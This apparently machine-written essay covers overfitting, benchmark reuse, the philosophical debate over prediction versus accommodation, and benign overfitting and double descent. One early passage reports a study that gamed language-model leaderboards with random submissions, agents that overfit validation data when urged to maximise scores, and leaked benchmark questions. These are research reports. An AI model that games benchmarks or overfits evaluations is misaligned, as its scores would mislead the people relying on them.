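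The two methods estimate the same gap between fit and accuracy, one by calculation and one by experiment. A parameter count is useful because it predicts this gap under certain conditions, so it adds little once someone has measured the gap directly on plenty of data. Sober can therefore still claim that simplicity is relevant, but only as an indirect sign of how much a model's fit overstates its accuracy.

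### How repeated use wears out a test set

A test set gradually loses its value as people use its results to decide what to try next. Suppose someone submits 1,000 random answer sheets to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers and learns the score of each sheet. The best sheet will get about 55 percent right by luck. If the person reverses every sheet that scored below half and then answers each question by majority vote, the resulting sheet will get about 79 percent right, but it will do no better than a coin toss on fresh questions. This works because each score reveals a little information about the whole set of answers, even though no single answer is disclosed.

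According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), the number of test cases needed to evaluate k hypotheses grows with log k if the hypotheses are fixed in advance. It grows with √k if each hypothesis may depend on earlier scores and every score has to be accurate. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt found that the number grows only with log k if a leaderboard reports only clear improvements on the best score so far. They suggested that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements do much the same without meaning to, which would explain why popular test sets have lasted so long.

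Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection can fail when a leaderboard ranks entries on several criteria at once, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. The requirement returns to √k even if the number of criteria grows only with log k. They also attacked four collections of tests for language models. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote, as in the example of the answer sheets. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the program took first place on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49 percent of trials on average. This rose to 95 percent when the leaderboard revealed the task-by-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. They leave open how often ordinary development overfits to a similar degree.

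Ordinary tuning seems to do much less harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing a network's training settings by its score on the test set, a forbidden but common practice. They compared eight network designs on each of five tasks, trying 30 random combinations of settings at a time. Tuning on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on a large image task and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on three tasks, and on each of the other two, only two adjacent designs swapped places.

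The ranking stayed the same because every design gained by a similar amount. When only one design at a time had the advantage, 18 of the 40 entries overtook a rival that should have ranked higher. Fregonara and colleagues also point out that random trials are a weak form of search. Someone who used each score to choose the next trial could overfit more.

AI agents that do machine-learning research search in that way. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents look for good models on eight data sets and told them after each attempt only whether it had beaten their best so far. These agents did as well as others that saw the full scores. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of replies, so the validation data could have led to at most that many final models. The union bound then gives a margin of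 0.047 with 5,000 validation cases.

In a second test, Bertran and colleagues had another agent condense a successful strategy into as few as 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent that had never seen the validation data could usually match the original result from this description. When they gave agents access to the validation data and urged them to put raising the score above everything else, 38 of 102 recorded models scored over 10 percent better on the validation data than on data the agents had never used. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short description. A description of a few words can't hold much information about the quirks of the validation set, which may be why benchmarks have remained useful after so much reuse.

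A test set can also fail without any tuning, if its questions end up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and their reference answers from 20 public benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. The score on those questions measured training error, so the guarantee for held-out data did not apply.

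### Is predictive accuracy too thin a goal?

Myrvold and Harper accept that AIC is useful but deny that its goal is the goal of science. That goal is predictive accuracy, which in Akaike's theorem means the expected fit to a repetition of the same experiment. Their example is Kepler's law that a planet's period is proportional to the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun. For the six planets known in Kepler's day, a fourth-degree polynomial comes closer to the actual periods than the law does, because the planets disturb each other slightly. If all future data were further measurements of the same six planets, the polynomial would predict better.

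A least-squares polynomial fitted to Myrvold and Harper's figures for the six planets would do badly at other distances. At the distance of Uranus, which astronomers discovered in 1781, it gives a period of about 170 years. The real period is 84 years, as Kepler's law predicts. AIC cannot detect the problem because it estimates accuracy only for new data of the same kind. BIC, cross-validation and held-out data from the six planets cannot detect it either.

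According to Myrvold and Harper, Newton was confident in applying the law at other distances because its parameters measure physical quantities. The exponent 3/2 implies that the sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. Each planet's orbit then yields a separate estimate of the acceleration the sun would cause at any chosen distance. At seven times the earth's distance, the six estimates agree to within 1 percent, ranging from 0.8055 to 0.8120 (in units of the earth's distance per year squared). The polynomial's coefficients do not measure anything in this way. In 1759 Halley's comet, whose path crosses a far wider range of distances than any of the six planets' orbits, returned as Alexis Clairaut had predicted from Newton's law.

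This objection does not refute Akaike's theorem, but it limits what one can conclude from it. Predictive accuracy is enough for a forecaster who expects more cases of the same kind, but a scientist who wants to know what will happen at an unexplored distance needs a reason to think that the same causes operate there. No penalty or held-out sample from the old range can provide that reason.

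## Data used to build a theory and data it predicted

Clairaut's forecast of the return of Halley's comet was off by about a month. Someone writing in 1760 could have matched the return more closely by proposing a theory of comets with an adjustable date and setting that date to the observed one. Most people would give such a theory no credit for the match. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether the way a theorist arrived at a theory affects how much the data support it.

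Philosophers call the two cases *accommodation* and *prediction*. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, quote the philosopher Roger White's 2003 definitions. In both cases the theory entails the data and the data are correct. The theory accommodates the data if the theorist built it specifically to entail them, and predicts the data otherwise. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, uses the looser word "fits" because many hypotheses make data probable without entailing them. *Predictivism* is the view that data support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted them than if it accommodated them.

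### Two senses of novelty

By White's definitions, a theory can predict something that everybody already knew. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos were stricter and counted a result as novel only if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory. This makes a result's support for a theory depend on accidents of timing. Suppose an astronomer had measured the bending of starlight in 1910. Einstein's 1915 theory and the starlight would both have been the same, but the measurement would not have been novel.

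In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar shifted attention from when people learned of a result to whether the theorist used it to build the theory. Dellsén prefers this sense of prediction because any benefits of predicting data also exist when a theorist knew of the data but didn't use them. But outsiders seldom know what a theorist used, and a theorist who had seen the data may have adjusted the theory to them without noticing. Schindler argues in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* that temporal novelty, where the data come after the theory, is therefore valuable, because nobody can tailor a theory to data that do not yet exist. He surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers. Most of the natural scientists and philosophers preferred theories that had predicted unknown results, but the social scientists had no such general preference.

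### Mendeleev's elements and Einstein's theory

In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev published a periodic table that grouped some sixty known elements by similarity and left gaps. In 1871 he described the elements that ought to fill three of the gaps. He predicted that the one below silicon would have an atomic weight of 72 and a density of 5.5. Chemists found all three elements, gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium, the one below silicon, in 1886. Germanium's discoverer measured an atomic weight of about 72.3 and a density of about 5.5.

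The three new elements count as predictions in both senses, while the sixty old ones are at least partly accommodations, because Mendeleev built the table around them. He also predicted several elements that do not exist, so the three successes are the best of a longer list of predictions. A prediction can also affect the data that later confirm it. The discoverer of gallium first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev had predicted about 5.9 and suggested that the sample was impure, and a new measurement gave 5.9. Mendeleev was right about gallium, but a chemist who remeasures only the results that disagree with a theory will tend to confirm the theory.

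General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is harder to classify. By the 1880s astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory implies (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein derived this figure from his theory in November 1915. Dellsén calls it a prediction, because Mercury's orbit seemingly played no role in the theory's construction. However, *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory (2010)* mentions already known data that guided Einstein as a target. Einstein had also calculated Mercury's orbit from an earlier version of the theory, which gave 18 arcseconds. In a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, he listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning that version. So Mercury's orbit helped him choose between versions, even if he didn't build the final theory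 from it.

The bending of starlight by the sun is a much clearer case of prediction, because nobody had measured it when Einstein worked out his theory. The theory gave 1.75 arcseconds for light that just grazes the sun, and British astronomers tested this at the eclipse of 1919, from Brazil and from an island off West Africa. Both expeditions got a result that agreed with the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a further result from Brazil disagreed, and the astronomers discarded it because they thought the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Philosophers still dispute whether the evidence of damage was good enough. Einstein could not have adjusted his theory to fit the eclipse data, but the astronomers knew what it predicted when they chose which results to keep.

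| Evidence | Known before the theory? | Used to build the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| The elements known in 1869 | Yes | Yes, at least in part |
| Gallium, scandium and germanium | No | No |
| Mercury's orbit | Yes | Disputed |
| Bending of starlight | No | No |

Historians and philosophers disagree about how much weight scientists gave to novel predictions. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that Mendeleev's few predictions counted for more than his accommodation of all the other elements. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* replies that scientists had already accepted both the periodic table and general relativity by the time their novel predictions came true. The historian Stephen Brush found that novel predictions made little difference to how scientists received general relativity, though he thinks they did help Mendeleev. Eric Scerri and John Worrall disagree with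 him about Mendeleev. How scientists reacted doesn't show whether they should have given predictions more weight, which depends on whether there is a reason to do so.

### The view that only the logical relation matters

John Stuart Mill saw no reason to give more weight to data a theory predicted than to data used to build it. He wrote in 1843 that successful predictions were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921, and explained that people think otherwise because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, which adds to the support from the data. Without that other reason, proposing the hypothesis first adds no support.

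On this view, how strongly data support a theory depends only on what the theory implies, what the data are and what else we know, so the theory's date and its author's intentions are irrelevant. The law of likelihood fits this view, because the probability of the data under a hypothesis does not depend on when somebody thought of the hypothesis.

Some predictivists have held that data used in building a theory cannot support it at all. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued for this view in 1984 on the grounds that such data had no chance of refuting the theory. Simple examples show that this goes too far. If 300 of 1,000 tickets drawn from an urn are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30 percent of the tickets are black, even though someone used those draws to construct it. In Deborah Mayo's example, a class's average test score is calculated from the students' scores,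 and the same scores prove it correct. Dellsén adds that if Giere were right, a well-supported theory would lose all its support whenever someone revised it to fit one more result.

The philosopher Colin Howson showed how ordinary probabilities can produce the appearance of predictivism. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 0.1. Theory A entails the observed result. Theory B has an adjustable constant with ten equally probable values, only one of which gives that result. After the observation, B's supporters set the constant to that value. This version of B had a probability of only 0.01 beforehand. It fits the result as well as A does, so A is ten times as probable. B is at a disadvantage because its initial probability was spread over values that would have fit other results, and the calculation is the same whether the theory or the observation came first.

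Worrall draws a similar distinction between a theory's core and the constants set from data. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the light and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. Given other evidence that light is a wave, the bands support a particular value of the wavelength, but they do not support the wave theory itself. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for one slit, that result supports the theory too. By this standard, it hardly matters what Einstein had in mind when he thought about Mercury. The agreement counts fully as support because his theory has no adjustable constant that could have changed 43 arcseconds to another figure.

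### When the order of events carries information

However, people often have to judge a theory without knowing how its author arrived at it. The philosopher Patrick Maher compares two people who each state the same results for 100 coin tosses. One has seen the first 99 tosses and guesses the last. The other stated the whole sequence in advance, and the first 99 tosses have proved correct. The hypothesis and the evidence are the same in both cases, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person very probably has some method that works.

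Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. The difference in trust then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern and expect it to continue. In Maher's version, the prediction was valuable because it was evidence of a connection between the tosses that nobody else could see.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) calculates such an effect for a murder case modelled on a real one. Police arrest a man who ran from a park with the victim's blood on his clothes. He claims that he only witnessed the murder and that the killer was a huge Samoan. Samoans make up about 1 percent of the local population. Laboratory tests also find a stranger's DNA at the scene. Its profile is about 300 times as probable if it came from a Samoan as if it came from someone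 else.

Mortera and Thompson's estimates for each piece of evidence give a 36 percent probability that the man is guilty if he described the killer before learning the DNA result, and over 90 percent if he already knew it. The probabilities differ because they estimate that a guilty man would have a 5 percent chance of telling this particular story if he didn't know the DNA result, and a 100 percent chance if he did. The order doesn't change the probability of the blood on his clothes. Mortera and Thompson accept that support depends only on how probable the evidence is under each theory, but they point out that the order of events can change those probabilities.

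### Hitchcock and Sober's argument from overfitting

In science, too, a theorist who has seen the data may have fitted the noise in them. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodating known data is faulty only when it does not guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes hers. They ask which theory will predict future data better.

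The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their answer depends on what the judge knows. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, it makes no difference who proposed it or how. If the theories differ but the judge can calculate an AIC score for each, the scores already allow for overfitting, so how the theories were produced again adds nothing. But if the judge knows neither the theories nor the methods behind them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit the first part of the data. Annie's success is not similar evidence, because her theory would fit the data she had seen whether or not she had overfitted them.

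The five points from the first section allow us to put numbers on this. Suppose that someone has fitted them with either the least-squares line or the fourth-degree polynomial and keeps the formula secret. Five new measurements then arrive at the same values of x, with fresh measurement errors, and the average squared error of the secret formula is no more than 0.25, the level of the noise. The line has about a 56 percent chance of doing this well and the polynomial about an 18 percent chance, so the success favours the line by about three to one. Someone who can read the formula knows which one it is already and learns nothing more about the method from its success. (The new measurements would still be evidence about whether the truth is a line.)

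A comparison such as 56 percent against 18 percent is called a likelihood inequality, and Hitchcock and Sober's argument needs two of them. Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, argues that there is no good reason to think the second is true. He also finds that the argument has a surprising implication in favour of accommodation. Such inequalities depend on the circumstances. If Penny had started with 1,000 points, fitting five parameters when two were enough would raise her expected error by only about 0.3 percent. She would then be almost as likely to succeed after overfitting as after careful work, so we could infer very little from her success about which she had done.

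### Does prediction cure the faults of accommodation?

Critics of accommodation blame it for two faults besides overfitting. Theorists may search the data until they find a pattern that arose by chance, or they may fudge, forcing a theory to fit the data by making it less plausible. For example, chemists once thought that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, some supporters of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

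Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, agrees that these faults are real but doubts that predictions are a good remedy. He accepts that an investor with a long record of correct forecasts deserves more trust than one who can only explain past prices. But neither investor in that example reveals a method, whereas scientists normally publish their theories and data. He argues that prediction loses most of its advantage once these are public.

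Syrjänen compares two researchers who each have the same two independently gathered sets of 200 observations. Researcher A fits a model to one set and predicts the other reasonably well. Researcher B fits an equally simple model to both sets and checks it by cross-validation. Syrjänen sees no good reason to prefer A's model, and thinks B's may be slightly better because it uses more data. In a regression with ten parameters, estimating them raises the expected squared prediction error by 5 percent of the noise variance with 200 observations and by 2.5 percent with 400. A could remove this difference by refitting to all 400 after the test, but would then have the same model as B.

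In discussing the practice of hunting for patterns, Syrjänen argues that predictions can mislead too. Researchers who have announced a prediction may try different analyses until one confirms it, or leave their failed predictions unpublished. If 20 teams each test a false prediction with the usual 5 percent risk of a chance success, the probability that at least one will succeed is 64 percent. Readers who see only that team's paper will think the prediction was confirmed. Hunting for patterns also does less harm in fields with strong background theory, such as physics, because scientists can dismiss most accidental patterns as implausible.

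Dellsén argues that accommodation has another advantage. If data existed before a hypothesis, nobody can have faked them to support it, whereas people who know what a theory predicts have a motive to find data that match. He thinks this is an extra reason, in contested subjects such as climate science, to trust models that researchers have adjusted to existing records.

In a 2023 article that Mortera and Thompson discuss, Syrjänen concludes that prediction and accommodation are roughly equal, and that accommodation may even be superior. This seems right for published models tested on plentiful data, but the case is weaker when the search for a model is hidden. The banks' trading strategies described earlier had excellent backtests, and their flaws became clear only from later returns. In one of Syrjänen's own examples, researchers who estimated people's ages from brain scans had a cross-validated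 error of about four years, but the error was about twice as large on scans from another country. Adding some of the new scans to the fit improved the model, as Syrjänen would expect, but the researchers only discovered the problem by predicting data they had not used.

### Are the outputs of trained models predictions?

Machine-learning researchers call every output of a model a prediction, even for a case in the training data. Pizzochero and Ratti ask how many of these outputs are predictions in the philosophers' sense. They treat training as the selection of one hypothesis from a family. A correct output is then an accommodation if the model was selected to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise. Read literally, this definition would make every correct answer on held-out data a prediction, but they reject this reading.

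Their main example is a neural network that classifies small images, or patches, of lymph-node tissue by whether they show breast cancer that has spread (metastasis). The patches come from two Dutch hospitals, Radboud University Medical Center and Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital, which prepare and stain their slides differently. Each supplied ten slides on which pathologists had marked the cancer. Pizzochero and Ratti trained the network on up to 32,000 patches from Radboud, keeping two of its slides out of training. They then tested it on those two slides and on all 34,904 patches from Canisius, and repeated the procedure five times with different random settings.

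They measured success by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The network scores each patch by how likely it is to show cancer, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous patch scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose three cancerous patches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The cancerous patch scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one cancerous and one healthy patch, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

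The average AUC was 0.98 on the unseen Radboud slides and 0.94 on the Canisius patches. Pizzochero and Ratti consider the gap small and conclude that the network had learned features of cancer that appear at both hospitals. The gap looks larger if we count mistakes. Among pairs of one cancerous and one healthy sample, the share that the network ordered wrongly rose from about 2 percent to about 6 percent. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if Canisius's stain raised every patch's score by the same amount. With the same cutoff, however, the network would report cancer in healthy tissue more often.

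Pizzochero and Ratti nevertheless count the Radboud successes as accommodation and the Canisius successes as mostly accommodation, because training selects a model for the patterns in its data, not for individual images. Their test for a pattern comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every detail. An unseen Radboud patch has the same patterns as the training patches, of both cancer and Radboud's stain, so training had already selected the network to get it right. A Canisius patch shares the patterns of cancer but has a different stain, so a correct answer is partly a prediction. A correct answer on a patch that shared no patterns with the training data would be luck, so on this account a reliable success can never be a pure prediction.

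To measure how far an output lies from the training data, they use the network's internal representation of each image, a list of 512 numbers scaled to length 1. The prediction score S is the average distance from an image to its k nearest training images, divided by √2 so that it lies between 0 and 1:

S = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / (k√2)

A score near 0 means the network represents the image much as it represents some of its training images. With k = 10, the median score was 0.11 for the Canisius patches the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. None of the correctly classified patches scored above 0.36. The network was also less confident about patches with higher scores, even when it was right. Pizzochero and Ratti found similarly low scores for ESM-2, a much larger model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. They tested it on 300 proteins that entered a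 public database about five years after its training data ended.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the network determines the distances. If it has learned to ignore the stain, a patch with an unfamiliar stain will be close to the training patches and receive a low score. We can't tell from the scores whether this has happened or the stains hardly differ. The median scores for correct answers were almost the same for the two hospitals, at 0.18 for Radboud and 0.19 for Canisius with k = 1,000.

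One objection is that the account would turn every scientific prediction into an accommodation, since the bending of starlight depends on features of gravity already present in Einstein's data. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that Einstein also relied on principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. A network, by contrast, has only very general constraints besides its training data.

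The word "accommodation" has changed meaning. Hitchcock and Sober distrusted accommodation because of overfitting, but a network that had only fitted chance features of its training patches would not have reached 0.98 on slides it had never seen. By their reasoning, the success at Radboud should be credited as a prediction. As Pizzochero and Ratti point out, that success is less informative about other hospitals, because a network that relied on Radboud's way of preparing slides would have done just as well there. Only the Canisius patches could have revealed that reliance.

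## Perfect fit that predicts well, and poor fit that predicts better

The fourth-degree polynomial matched five noisy observations exactly and predicted badly, as most textbooks would lead one to expect. Yet some methods with zero training error on noisy data, including large neural networks, predict new cases well. In some other problems, a standard method can predict well only by fitting the training data worse than a hypothesis that always answers zero. In both situations, what a training error implies about prediction depends on the method that produced it.

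### Why an exact fit need not hurt

*Interpolation* means fitting every training case exactly, and it can be harmless. We can change the least-squares line from the five-point example, y = 0.1 + x, at only the five observed inputs so that it passes through each observation. The altered function has a training error of zero. If new values of x can fall anywhere between 0 and 4, the chance that one exactly equals an old value is zero, so the altered function has the same true error as the original line, 0.26.

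An exact fit to past data therefore does not determine what a hypothesis predicts for new cases. The hypothesis that memorised the tasted papayas failed because it labelled all the others "not tasty". If its predictions for those had been sensible, memorising the tasted ones would have done no harm.

Interpolation hurts prediction when new cases have the same inputs as old ones, as in the original five-point calculation, because an exact fit repeats the old noise. It is harmless only if new cases seldom have the same inputs as old ones and the method confines the effect of the noise to inputs near the training cases.

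### Random labels and double descent

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted the labels almost perfectly. Networks of the same kind trained on correct labels classified new photographs well. A family of models that can fit any labels on its training cases has too much capacity for the usual guarantees about prediction on new cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based only on a network's architecture are usually too weak to explain how well it predicts.

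In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named a related pattern *double descent*. As a model family gains parameters, the true error first falls and then rises, as the classical trade-off implies. It peaks near the point where the family first has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the pattern back to at least 1989.

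Linear regression shows both descents with exact formulas. Suppose 20 outcomes are pure noise with variance σ², and someone tries to predict them from k independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, all unrelated to the outcomes. The best prediction is always 0, with a true error of σ². For k up to 18, least squares has the true error given earlier, σ² × 19/(19 − k).

With more than 20 inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit exactly, so the best-fit rule no longer determines the answer. The usual choice is the *minimum-norm* fit, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent, which starts from coefficients of zero and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the training error, also arrives at this fit if its steps are small. For k of at least 22, the true error of the minimum-norm fit is

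σ² × (1 + 20 / (k − 21))

| Inputs | Training error (units of σ²) | True error (units of σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.11 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 19.00 |
| 22 | 0 | 21.00 |
| 30 | 0 | 3.22 |
| 40 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.02 |

The second descent occurs because the true error here is σ² plus the sum of the squared coefficients, and extra inputs make an exact fit possible with smaller coefficients. With 1,000 inputs, many tiny contributions add up to each outcome. On a new case, the inputs take unrelated values, so the contributions mostly cancel. With 20 inputs, only one exact fit exists, so its coefficients can't be made smaller. In every row from 22 inputs onwards, the training error is zero, while the true error falls from 21 to 1.02.

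### Hiding the noise in weak directions

None of the 1,000 inputs in that example affected the outcome, so there was no signal to lose. If one had mattered, the minimum-norm fit would have estimated its coefficient at only about 2 percent of the true value on average, because it spreads the effect over all the inputs. Interpolation is harmless only if the signal stands out from the inputs that absorb the noise.

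Suppose that there are 100 cases. One strong input has variance 1, and the outcome equals this input plus noise with variance σ². There are also 10,000 weak inputs, each with a variance of 0.0001 and no relation to the outcome. The fit works out roughly as follows:

1. The variances of the weak inputs add up to 1, and their values in any two cases are nearly uncorrelated. Together, they affect the strong input's coefficient as a ridge penalty of 1 would. Since the squares of the strong input add up to about 100, the fit keeps about 100/101 of the signal.
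2. The weak inputs absorb what remains, which is about σ² of squared noise per case. This takes coefficients whose squares add up to about 100σ².
3. On a new case, these coefficients multiply inputs with a variance of 0.0001, so they add only about 0.01σ² to the error.
4. Estimating the strong input's coefficient from 100 noisy cases adds another 0.01σ².

The exact fit thus has a true error of about 1.02σ², compared with 1.01σ² for least squares on the strong input alone. The coefficients still contain the noise, but it hardly affects new predictions.

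Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Their *benign overfitting* is an exact fit to noisy data whose true error nonetheless approaches the lowest possible. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. (A direction is a weighted combination of inputs.) Two measures describe the directions after the first k:

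r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

Both count how many directions effectively share the remaining variance. If p directions share it equally, both equal p. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of the number of cases n. Bartlett and colleagues call a problem benign if these three ratios shrink to zero as n grows:

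- r₀/n, so that the total variance is small enough for the signal to survive.
- k*/n, so that there are few strong directions to estimate.
- n/R_{k*}, so that there are far more weak directions than cases.

In the example, the ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The error that noise adds is bounded above and below by constant multiples of σ² times the sum of the last two ratios.

These conditions can be strict. If the variances follow a fixed pattern in infinitely many directions, with the kth variance, λ_k, proportional to 1/(k^α × ln(k + 1)^β), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Overfitting is benign for many more patterns if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of cases.

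### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many exact fits are between harmless and disastrous. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by what happens to their true error as the number of training cases grows without limit.

| Type | Limit of the true error | Example of an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible | An average of all observations, with weights that become infinite at zero distance |
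| Tempered | Higher than the lowest possible, but limited | Copying the nearest observation |
| Catastrophic | Infinite for quantities, or as bad as random guesses for classification | A polynomial with as many coefficients as observations |

Joining neighbouring observations with straight lines is also tempered. A prediction a fraction t of the way between two observations has a noise variance of ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages (2/3)σ². With dense observations, the true error is therefore about 1.67σ², compared with 2σ² for copying the nearest observation. More data never removes the excess over σ², because each prediction still relies on only one or two noisy observations.

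Mallinar and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks trained to an exact fit are tempered. They trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the labels. Flipping more labels led to more errors on new images, and the effect persisted as they added training images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, overfitting was benign after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the noise, but tempered once it was trained to an exact fit.

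For kernel regression, a flexible relative of linear regression, Mallinar and colleagues show that if the variances fall off as 1/k^α, the excess error of an exact fit approaches (α − 1)σ². This agrees with the results of Bartlett and colleagues, because the excess error vanishes as α approaches 1, the borderline they found. The two papers differ in emphasis mainly because they study different limits. Bartlett and colleagues find benign overfitting most readily when the number of directions outgrows the number of cases, while Mallinar and colleagues keep the problem fixed and add cases, which is closer to what happens when someone collects more data for the same task.

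Networks of different sizes can also fit their training data exactly yet differ in how well they predict. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 30 percent of the training images wrong labels. All three learned the correctly labelled images first and eventually fitted the wrong labels too. The largest network's test loss rose while it learned the wrong labels, then began to fall again after about 7,000 passes through the data. The smallest network's test loss rose and did not fall again, and the middle one's stopped improving. Since all three fitted the data about equally well, Kubo and colleagues conclude that a perfect fit is not enough for benign overfitting.

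### Wilson's case that none of this is special

Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, argues that these phenomena are neither mysterious nor peculiar to deep networks. He says a method can predict well with a family large enough to fit anything, as long as it favors some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. He calls this preference a *soft inductive bias*, in contrast to a hard restriction on the family.

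His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term:

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If the weight on misfit is large enough, the polynomial fits the data almost exactly. When the data lie on a straight line, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is that line. The polynomial also fits pure noise, so, like the networks in the 2017 experiment, it can memorise random data and still predict well from structured data. Wilson also reproduced that experiment's results on partly mislabelled photographs with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method.

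In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) varied the strength of such a preference. They fitted noisy samples of three curves with Legendre polynomials, a standard set of polynomials of increasing degree, scaled so that higher degrees needed larger coefficients. When there were fewer parameters than observations, the fit was unique, so the preference made no difference, but the error depended heavily on the highest degree allowed. When there were many more parameters than observations, the highest degree hardly affected the error. The strength of the preference did affect it, though a wide range of strengths worked well.

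Wilson's formal argument extends the guarantee for finite families. Before seeing the data, assign each hypothesis h a weight P(h), as structural risk minimization does for whole families. Then give each hypothesis the share d × P(h) of the accepted chance of failure d, instead of dividing d equally. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that, with probability at least 1 − d, every hypothesis satisfies

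True(h) ≤ Train(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / (2m) )

In this formula, the weight P(h) of the hypothesis that the method selects replaces the size of the family. If P(h) halves with each bit needed to write h down in a code chosen beforehand, then with 50,000 cases and d = 0.05, the margin is 0.083 for a hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits and 0.26 for one that takes 10,000.

The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which gives a margin above 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee about error on new data. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who compressed a network with millions of parameters and showed, with at least 95 percent confidence, that its error on CIFAR-10 was below 16.6 percent.

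The strongest dissent concerns how much such bounds explain. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) examine PAC-Bayes bounds, which Wilson also relies on. These bounds apply to a probability distribution over hypotheses and include a penalty that grows as the distribution chosen after seeing the data moves further from a *prior* distribution. For most of these bounds, Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the best available guarantee depends only on how much prior probability falls on hypotheses with each level of training error. A good guarantee is therefore possible only if the prior gave enough weight to hypotheses that turned out to fit the data well.

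In their example, there are 500 cases and two hypotheses, one always right on the data and the other wrong half the time. If the prior gives each a probability of 1/2, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.062. If the prior gives the good hypothesis only one chance in a million, the limit rises to 0.19. Researchers often obtain a good prior by training on part of the data. The resulting guarantee is usually close to the one they would get by holding out the rest of the data as a test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that such a calculation reveals much about why the network predicts well.

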